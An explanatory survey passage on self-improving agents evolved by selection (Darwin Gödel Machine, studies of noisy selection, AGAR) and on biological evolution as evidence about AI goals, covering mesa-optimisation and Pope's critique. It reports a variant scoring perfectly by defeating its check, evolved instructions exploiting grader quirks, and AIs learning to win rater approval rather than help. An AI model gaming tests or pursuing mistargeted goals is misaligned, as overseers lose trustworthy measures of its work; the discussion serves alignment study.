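The same method can evolve the agent that writes the mutations. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a theoretical AI that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with tests.

Each agent consists of a fixed language model and evolving Python code that gives it tools and a way of working. The first agent could run commands and view or replace whole files. In each of 80 rounds, a parent agent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature, and programs it into a copy of itself. The system tests the child on coding tasks and adds it to an archive if it runs and can still edit code.

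An agent with a low score stays in the archive but is less likely to become a parent. An agent's chance of becoming a parent rises with its score and falls with the number of working children it already has, but never reaches zero. The tests measure the ability to edit code, which an agent also needs in order to reproduce, so Zhang and colleagues assume that better coders will also be better at improving themselves.

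The table gives the percentage of tasks solved. SWE-bench consists of real problems in Python software, and Polyglot of exercises in several programming languages.

| Test | First agent | Best evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| Polyglot, the 50 tasks used in evolution | 14.0 | 38.0 |
| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2 | 30.7 |
| SWE-bench, with a newer model (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 19.0 | 59.5 |
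| Polyglot, with the agent evolved on SWE-bench | 14.2 | 28.9 |
| SWE-bench, with the agent evolved on Polyglot | 20.0 | 24.5 |

The best Polyglot agent scored 7 points lower on the full benchmark than on the tasks used to select it, while the first agent scored the same on both. Such a drop is normal when an agent is chosen for having the highest of many noisy scores. Most of the gain was still real, since it carried over to other tasks and another model. The evolved agents could view files by line, replace single passages, and make several attempts before choosing one. The SWE-bench agent roughly equalled the best open human-designed agent at the time, but not the best closed ones.

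Zhang and colleagues ran two controls. In one, the first agent wrote all the modifications, so improvements in coding could not improve later modifications. In the other, there was no archive, and each new agent had to build on the latest working one. Both did worse than the full system on both benchmarks. These controls are more informative than most in this field, but one SWE-bench run takes about two weeks, so the comparison is slow to repeat. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes an experiment in which a variant got a perfect score by defeating the check.

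Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored worse than their own parents, so an agent's score can be a misleading guide to how well its descendants will do. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) attributes to Wang and colleagues, therefore introduces a successor that chooses parents by how well their descendants have done. This successor outperformed earlier methods on both benchmarks in less time. Another successor, Hyperagents, can also edit the procedure for proposing modifications, which was largely fixed in the original machine (*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, 2026).

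### When selection cannot find the better agent

The Darwin Gödel Machine started from a deliberately simple agent, so large improvements were possible. Smaller improvements are difficult to detect. Suppose one agent solves a task in 50 per cent of attempts and a modified version solves it in 55 per cent. If each makes one attempt and a coin toss decides ties, the better agent wins only 52.5 per cent of comparisons. Picking the better agent 95 per cent of the time takes about 540 attempts by each agent.

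*The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, November 2026) argued that this is the main obstacle to evolving agents. The study covered seven evolution methods and six language models, and used more than 10 million model calls. In all seven methods the language model stays fixed, while its instructions, memories or surrounding software evolve.

One study tested selection directly by generating 100 "skills", pieces of written advice for an agent, and measuring how much each one helped on 11 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. It then checked how often different selection rules picked the better of two skills.

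| Selection rule | Better skill chosen |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 50.0% |
| Score from one attempt | 49.7% |
| Rules of two published methods, GEPA and SkillOpt-Lite, with two attempts | 48.6% |
| Three kinds of language-model judge | 45.4% to 49.0% |

None did better than chance. This test used one set of skills and one benchmark, so the result may not extend to all seven methods. But Zeng and colleagues found the same problem in 16 complete runs of GEPA and SkillOpt-Lite. The runs' own scores showed improvements of 7 to 9 percentage points. When the researchers retested the agents with eight attempts per task, the changes ranged from +0.4 to −3.2 points. Selection had mostly favored agents that scored well by luck, and separate runs of the same method diverged.

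Zeng and colleagues conclude that language models propose good changes but that selection fails to recognise them. Their evidence for good proposals is weaker than their evidence for failed selection. In another set of 100 skills, always using the best one for each task would have raised success from 49.2 to 61.8 per cent. By their own calculation, though, all but about 3 points of this gain would appear even if the skills were equally good. The best single skill beat the average by 8.3 points over 160 attempts, which is about what chance alone would produce for the best of 100 equally good skills. Some proposals do seem useful, but most of those probably help only a little.

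On some benchmarks, evolved agents had gained 10 to 40 points, far more than luck could explain. Zeng and colleagues picked the evolved instruction most likely to be responsible and gave only that sentence to the original agent, which reproduced a median of 90 per cent of the gain. The sentence usually exploited a quirk of the scoring, such as a grader that accepted only one format for a correct answer. After they repaired the scoring, the median gain fell from 17.6 to 0.8 points. Noisy selection can still detect a change that has a large effect on many tasks at once, as exploiting a scoring flaw does.

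The noise also affects comparisons between methods. Across 171 published results, the new method led its strongest rival by a median of 3.4 points, and nearly all of these results came from a single evolution run. To detect a true lead of Δ points with the usual 80 per cent power, each method needs about

*N* = 2 × (2.8/Δ)² × *s*²

runs, where *s* is the standard deviation of a single run's score. On Terminal-Bench *s* is typically about 4.1 points, so a lead of 3.4 points takes 23 runs per method.

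These results do not cover AlphaEvolve. Zeng and colleagues note that program evolution often has exact scores and retests that take little compute, and that they did not study whether noise also limits it. A sphere packing gets the same score every time, whereas an agent may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next.

### Gains on some tasks, losses on others

A second study from November 2026 is more favourable to evolved agents. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface*, ran four methods in two agent programs, on banking tasks and Terminal-Bench 2. They tested each of the 16 resulting agents eight times per task. Eleven had a higher average success rate than the agent they started from, and ten improved on tasks not used during evolution.

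Each of the 16 agents also failed all eight attempts at some task that the original agent had solved at least once. One agent's success rate rose by 5.2 points while it gained 13 tasks and lost 10. Some of these changes are luck, since an agent that solves a task one time in ten has a 43 per cent chance of failing it eight times in a row. Eight of the eleven better agents also cost more per attempt.

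The two studies are easier to reconcile when the methods are considered separately. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the two methods that focus on engineering the agent's software and tools, AHE and HyperAgents, improved the average in all eight cases. The two that mainly turn feedback into reusable lessons, GEPA and A-Evolve, did so in only three of eight. Zeng and colleagues' direct tests of selection used written skills, GEPA and SkillOpt-Lite. Changes to software may have larger effects, which a noisy test can detect, but neither study tested this explanation.

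Wang and colleagues also tested whether selection picks the parent whose offspring will improve most. They took groups of four agents and let each agent produce three children. On the banking tasks, the existing selection rules chose the best parent 9 per cent of the time in one agent program and 18 per cent in the other, below the 25 per cent expected from random choice. On the coding tasks, the rules chose the best parent 56 and 60 per cent of the time. Each figure comes from a single group of four agents. The measure also subtracts the parent's own score, so an agent that scored well by luck will look like a poor parent.

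They used their findings to design a new method, which had the highest success rate in all four settings. It beat the best rival by 0.9 to 1.6 points, with one evolution run per setting. By Zeng and colleagues' estimates, a lead that small from single runs is not enough to rank the methods.

### Adding reinforcement learning tools

Ordinary selection values a program by its own score. Reinforcement learning usually values a situation by the rewards that are likely to follow from it. Li, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *AGAR*, bring this idea into program evolution by choosing parents according to

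*f* + *γV*,

where *f* is a program's score, *V* is an estimate of its worth as an ancestor, and *γ*, normally 0.95, sets how much that estimate counts. Suppose one program scores 0.65 and seems to have no room for improvement, while another scores 0.60 with an estimated *V* of 0.10. The second has the higher total, 0.695. With *γ* at zero, the rule reduces to selection by score alone.

AGAR adds other tools from reinforcement learning. One is meant to identify which changes caused an improvement, another controls when to explore, and a memory stores earlier attempts. They produce text that guides the language model, whose weights never change, so there is no policy gradient. The estimate *V* comes from a rule of thumb or a language model and is not learned from how descendants performed.

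Li and colleagues compared two versions of AGAR with two published systems on 19 tasks, using two language models and three runs per setting. They divided each score by the best result on that task before averaging.

| System | With DeepSeek-V4-Flash | With GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvolve | 0.855 | 0.897 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 0.919 | 0.929 |
| AGAR, basic version | 0.949 | 0.979 |
| AGAR, combined version | 0.990 | 0.972 |

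Most of the advantage came from the programming contests. On five of those contests, the researchers also tried a simple loop that repeatedly rewrote the best program so far. AGAR's average was 14.6 per cent higher than the loop's, but two tasks accounted for nearly all of the difference, and on another AGAR did 14.5 per cent worse.

Li and colleagues did not measure what each reinforcement learning tool contributed, because three runs would be too few to distinguish the differences from noise. They also left the effect of setting *γ* above zero to future work. AGAR's scores are therefore evidence for the system as a whole, and it is unknown whether valuing programs as ancestors contributed to them.

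## Biological evolution as evidence about evolved minds

Biological evolution has run on a far larger scale than any experiment with artificial agents, and it is the only selection process that has produced anything like the human mind. Writers on AI use it as evidence about whether a similar process could produce human intelligence again, and whether the resulting minds would pursue the quantity that selection favoured.

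### The feasibility argument

The philosopher David Chalmers argues that evolution produced human intelligence mechanically, and that if evolution can do this, people can probably build human-level AI before long. The roboticist Hans Moravec compares building AI to the early history of aircraft, when birds and bats had already shown that flight was possible.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguish two versions of this argument. In the first, evolution's success is a sign that workable designs for intelligence are not too hard to find, so engineers will probably find one by some method of their own. In the second, engineers could run genetic algorithms on computers fast enough to match the selection that took place in nature. Only the second version depends on how much computation it would take to repeat evolution.

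Evolution cannot have tried every possible genome. Shulman and Bostrom cite a very rough estimate by Baum that between 10<sup>30</sup> and 10<sup>40</sup> creatures have ever lived, while a string of 200 bits has about 10<sup>60</sup> possible values. They base their own estimate of the computing speed needed on nervous systems, since a fitness function for intelligence would probably have to run each candidate's brain. About 10<sup>19</sup> insects are alive at any time. If each has 100,000 neurons, as a fruit fly does, the total is 10<sup>24</sup> neurons, and a further factor of ten to cover all other animals gives 10<sup>25</sup>. A computer would have to simulate these neurons through a billion years of evolution and finish within one year. The table shows how the required speed depends on the detail of the simulation.

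| Model of a neuron | Operations per neuron per simulated second | Operations per second for a one-year run |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons treated together | 1 to 10 | 10<sup>34</sup> to 10<sup>35</sup> |
| Very simple neuron | 1,000 | 10<sup>37</sup> |
| Realistic electrical behaviour | 1.2 million | 10<sup>40</sup> |
| Neuron divided into many compartments | 10<sup>9</sup> to 10<sup>10</sup> | 10<sup>43</sup> to 10<sup>44</sup> |

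Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10<sup>31</sup> to 10<sup>44</sup>, so their lower end is a thousandth of what these inputs imply. The fastest supercomputer in 2012 performed 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second. At the pace they assume, a tenfold gain every 6.7 years, a century of progress would only just reach the bottom of their range.

The estimate may be far too high, because most natural selection had little to do with intelligence. It also acted on traits such as immune systems, and evolution kept producing mutations that had always been lethal. An engineer could avoid some of this waste and set gradually harder tests, much as the Avida researchers rewarded simpler logic functions. Shulman and Bostrom cannot say whether this would reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. On the other hand, their estimate leaves out the computation needed to simulate bodies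 and surroundings, which biological evolution did not have to simulate.

### Why observers always see success

The calculation also assumes that simulating evolution on a single planet is enough. Shulman and Bostrom compare a universe in which most planets with life produce human-level intelligence with one in which only one such planet in 10<sup>1000</sup> does. In both universes, everyone who evolved the intelligence to ask how rare it is lives on a planet that produced it. If it is as rare as in the second universe, a computer might have to simulate vast numbers of planets.

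How much people can learn from their own existence depends on an unsettled question about probability. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were randomly drawn from all observers of some kind, such as all evolved intelligent beings. Every such observer finds that evolution produced intelligence, whichever universe is real, so this finding doesn't change the odds of which universe is real.

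Under the self-indication assumption, people should also favour hypotheses on which more observers like them exist. If the two universes seemed equally likely beforehand, this makes easy evolution 10<sup>1000</sup> times as likely as hard evolution, enough to outweigh practically any biological evidence. But it also makes people certain that infinitely many observers like them exist, if they initially gave that idea any positive probability. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that such strong conclusions from so little evidence may seem objectionable.

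Without the self-indication assumption, the useful evidence comes from traits that human ancestors didn't need. Suppose that echolocation evolves on either 1 per cent or 100 per cent of planets like Earth, and that both seem equally likely. Finding it on Earth makes the second hypothesis 100 times as likely as the first.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses evolved memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows and elephants also became intelligent independently. These cases suggest that such abilities are not extremely hard to evolve from that wormlike ancestor.

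They don't rule out other possible obstacles. Nervous systems evolved only once, so the step that produced them could have needed extraordinary luck. The step from a crow's abilities to a human's could also be hard. Only humans have taken it, but that wouldn't be surprising even if the step were easy, since the first species to take it may prevent others from following. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evolutionary record is consistent with intelligence being exceedingly hard to evolve, although the record rules out many particular ways it could be hard.

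### What gradient-trained models have changed

Models trained by gradient descent have largely replaced evolution as evidence that engineers can build general problem-solvers. Language models now write programs, help find new mathematics and supply the mutations in systems such as AlphaEvolve. Observer selection doesn't weaken this evidence, because people would still have existed to observe the result if neural networks had failed. Training the largest of these models takes less than a billionth of the computation at the low end of Shulman and Bostrom's range, so engineers evidently did not have to repeat evolution first.

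This success is much weaker evidence that selection alone could produce such minds. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so their training draws on the results of biological evolution and thousands of years of culture. The evolution strategies that improved models with billions of parameters also started from models that gradient descent had trained. Whether a genetic algorithm could get from random genotypes to human-level intelligence at an affordable cost is about as uncertain as it was in 2012.

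### Organisms as adaptation-executers

The argument about goals starts from a claim by the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides (1992), in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, that individual organisms are better thought of as executing adaptations than as maximising fitness. Over many generations, selection built mechanisms that tended to increase reproduction, but it cannot fit an animal's behaviour to a particular situation. These mechanisms now control behaviour, whether or not they still increase reproduction.

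If a woman salts her eggs, for example, Tooby and Cosmides would ask what mechanism makes people like salt and how it helped ancestors who needed salt and had trouble finding it, not how salting her eggs increases her fitness. When such mechanisms pursue goals, the goals are likely to be immediate, such as staying warm or protecting an infant.

The taste for sugar is the usual example. Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, calls it an adaptation whether or not it helps anyone reproduce today. It led our ancestors to scarce calories and now leads people to sweets. Contraception similarly lets people satisfy a desire for sex without having children. Symons points out that most people in industrial societies choose to have far fewer children than they could, and that they know this because they can see similar couples with very large families.

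Symons also describes the Efe, hunter-gatherers in the Ituri Forest, whom Robert Bailey studied soon after tobacco and cannabis reached them. Some walked four and a half hours to a village, worked there for two hours and walked back the same day, for a supply that lasted 12 hours. Smoking damaged their health. Men who smoked also tended to have fewer possessions, and men with fewer possessions tended to have fewer wives. No ancestral environment contained these drugs, so selection could not have produced defenses against them.

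Tooby and Cosmides also suspect that no computational system could have "maximize your fitness" as a goal. Symons compares such a mind to a chess program that consists only of the rule "win". The comparison shows that an agent needs more than a goal to know how to act, but an agent with enough knowledge could work out the steps. For example, a person who understands heredity can set out to leave as many descendants as possible, though hardly anyone does.

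### Two levels of explanation

Critics object that an organism can both execute adaptations and maximise fitness. Biologists distinguish how a behaviour works from why it evolved, a distinction that *Why Do We Do What We Do?* traces to Ernst Mayr and Niko Tinbergen in the 1960s. The chess computer Deep Blue searched for strong positions by executing instructions, and an organism could likewise maximise its expected fitness by executing adaptations. On this view, someone who eats too many sweets is still maximising expected fitness, but with outdated expectations.

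Tooby and Cosmides (1990) had made a similar complaint about their opponents in *The Past Explains the Present*. They thought that biologists who inferred from selection for fitness that organisms strive for fitness were confusing the evolutionary process with psychological mechanisms. They accepted that treating organisms as maximisers can be useful for thinking, as long as nobody takes it literally. Both sides therefore recognise two levels of explanation.

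The remaining disagreement is about which description predicts behaviour in new conditions. Deep Blue calculated a value for each position and chose its moves accordingly, so it kept looking for strong positions even in games unlike any before. People who know exactly how contraception affects their number of children use it for that reason, whereas fitness maximisers with outdated expectations should change their behaviour once they learn the facts. In this case, people's actual desires predict their behaviour much better than fitness does.

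### Objectives that training did not specify

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) applies this distinction to AI. It defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Similarly, a system that behaves as if it were maximising something isn't necessarily an optimiser.

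Training is an optimiser, with a base objective such as total reward. If it produces a network that also searches, Hubinger and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimiser and its internal objective a mesa-objective. Programmers write the base objective, but training determines the mesa-objective, and the two can differ. Suppose an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. Heading for doors and heading for red things earn the same reward there, so training could produce either objective. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, an agent that had learned to head for red things would navigate skilfully to a red object instead of a door.

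They expect internal search to be more useful in varied environments. In their simplified model, an environment has *N* situations that each need a different policy, and training has a budget of *P* bits of optimisation. Building an agent that can do *x* bits of searching for itself costs *f*(*x*), and training spreads the rest of the budget over all the situations. Each situation then receives a total of

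(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*.

For example, if *f*(*x*) is *x*², the best value of *x* is *N*/2, provided the budget allows it. Leaving the search to the agent becomes more worthwhile as the number of situations grows.

Hubinger and colleagues use biological evolution as an illustration, contrasting plants, which follow simple rules that selection built in, with humans, who plan and can therefore pursue their own objectives in ways that lower their fitness. They call this "an evocative analogy" and only to some extent an existence proof, and they do not expect it to withstand close scrutiny. Their case for AI rests mainly on the point that good performance in training can fit several objectives. This establishes that a system could learn a different objective from the intended one, but it does not establish how likely this is.

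### Genomes build learners

Quintin Pope's main criticism is that evolution selects genomes, which build brains that then learn from their own experiences, whereas gradient training adjusts the learner itself. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Pope uses this difference to reject a prediction that AI systems will suddenly gain general abilities while the methods that kept them aligned with human wishes fail.

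By Pope's rough calculation, a brain that updates twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, during which selection adjusts the genome once. Most animals' learning is lost when they die. Once human culture could pass on even a ten-thousandth of that learning, knowledge could accumulate about 100,000 times as fast as through genes. AI developers don't discard billions of learning steps for every step they keep, so Pope doesn't expect a similar jump in AI.

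Pope applies the same reasoning to goals. People today learn their values from birth in the modern environment rather than carrying over values they learned in the ancestral one, so ancestral and modern humans are like two separate training runs. He argues that to reproduce evolution's result, a developer would have to build an inner learner whose objective ignores human values, give it billions of times more optimisation than the outer process, and let it run without supervision.

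This is a strong objection to treating contraception as a direct precedent for AI, but it is weaker when applied to the innate part of human motivation. People learn to like particular sweets during their lives, but selection shaped the underlying response to sugar in one environment, and that response now operates in another. Pope's longer reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, adds that ancestral humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not attach a reward to it. A language model can represent what its developers want, though training won't necessarily make the model pursue it.

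Pope's critics accept some of these differences but not his conclusion that evolution is no evidence at all. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that explaining one development in human history is no reason to ignore the rest, and that the same standard would rule out most comparisons of this kind. Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, disputes that gradient descent corresponds to human learning. Deep learning separates training from use, while people learn throughout their lives, and training a broadly capable model takes an internet's worth of text. Shulman and Bostrom note that wild crows pass on patterns of tool use, so the contrast between animals and humans is also less sharp than Pope's account implies.

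Other critics think evolution is evidence for optimism. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* argues that, as far as the analogy holds, AI systems should be likely to do what training selected them to do. On this view, selection favoured a liking for sweet food, and people still like it. The practical problem remains, however, because a developer who wants an agent to reach doors may get one that approaches red things, which is exactly what training favoured.

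*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argues that human intelligence has been a great reproductive success, since humans numbered fewer than 10 million before agriculture and now number billions. It also argues that if intelligent species regularly abandoned reproduction, the historical record should contain traces of some that died out. The absence of such traces is weak evidence if human-level intelligence has appeared only once. Observer selection also applies, because only a species that has survived so far can look back on its success. A large population also doesn't show that its members are trying to maximise fitness.

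### The debate in 2025 and 2026

The dispute resumed in 2025 with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use human evolution to argue that gradient descent will not reliably give AI systems the goals their developers intend. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement, they write that a human rater's approval is equally consistent with two targets, being helpful and getting the human to say the AI was helpful. They guess that a superintelligence built by gradient descent would pass through a stage with many shallow drives, somewhat like a squirrel's, and inherit "messy and mistargeted goals".

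*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* argues that training a model for a particular task is more like selective breeding than natural selection. Unlike natural selection, a breeder has a purpose, can inspect the animals and can change the criteria in the next generation. Other critics of the book argued that such differences systematically favour optimism. Its defenders replied that the analogy was just one part of the argument, which also covers problems that appear only after AI systems reflect on themselves or build new ones.

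Breeding is the better comparison for a developer who tests models and adjusts the training. But a breeder can select only for what shows up in tests, so better intentions don't by themselves close the gap between the two targets of approval. Eicher's simulations and Brennan and colleagues' model, both from 2026, show how selection on test results can favour unwanted behaviour. Both depend on assumptions about what the tests reward, and developers can check those assumptions more easily than they can settle whether an analogy with human history holds.

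### When the training method is itself evolutionary

Pope's objection concerns what lies between selection and behaviour, and this differs from one kind of artificial evolution to another.

| Method | What selection acts on | Closeness to biological evolution |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm with fixed controllers | Network weights | Competing lineages, but no learning during life |
| Evolution strategy on a language model | One list of weights, through scored variants | No lasting lineages; closer to gradient training |
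| Evolved reward function | The rule that an agent learns from | Selection between lives and learning within them |
| Agent code with mutations by a language model | Instructions and software around a fixed model | Variation is informed, and the model's existing tendencies persist |
| Self-copying programs | Code, including the code for copying | Reproduction without an experimenter's score |

The analogy is closest for agents with evolved reward functions. Such an agent pursues a reward that nobody wrote, and it can take millions of learning steps for each step of selection. This fits much of Pope's description, though the ratio is smaller than the billions he gives for humans. The simulated bird that valued novelty more than worms resembles, on a small scale, the human taste for sugar.

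Fixed controllers lack this inner learner, so the lesson about inherited tastes doesn't carry over directly. But Pope's point about separate training runs doesn't apply to them either. If someone moves an evolved robot to a new building, it is still controlled by the weights that selection shaped in the old one. It may then go to a door or to something red, depending on which rule evolved. A genetic algorithm can't distinguish the two rules using scores from red-door mazes, just as gradient descent can't using rewards.

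The form of the genotype may also affect whether an evolved agent runs a search of its own. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that DNA acts as an "information funnel" because a genome has to specify a brain indirectly, which favours compact designs. A general search procedure is a compact way to produce complex behaviour. An evolutionary algorithm has this funnel if it evolves a short genotype for building a network, but not if it evolves every weight separately. Hubinger and colleagues also count genetic algorithms, like gradient descent, as local search, so a complex optimiser must be reachable through intermediate forms that perform well enough. The Avida lineages that passed through harmful mutations show that a population can cross some gaps in that path, but not that it could evolve an internal planner.

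Natural selection applies almost literally to self-copying programs. *The Selfish Machine*, a critique of Dan Hendrycks's argument that AI systems will evolve to be selfish, accepts that natural selection can operate in any medium that meets its minimal conditions. The paper also discusses the optimists' argument that AI systems have no reason to share the human drive for dominance, because natural selection did not produce them. That argument does not apply to programs that compete to copy themselves. Selection favours whatever gets these programs copied, even if they have no desire to reproduce. In Ofria's experiment, this included behaviour that defeated the experimenter's test.
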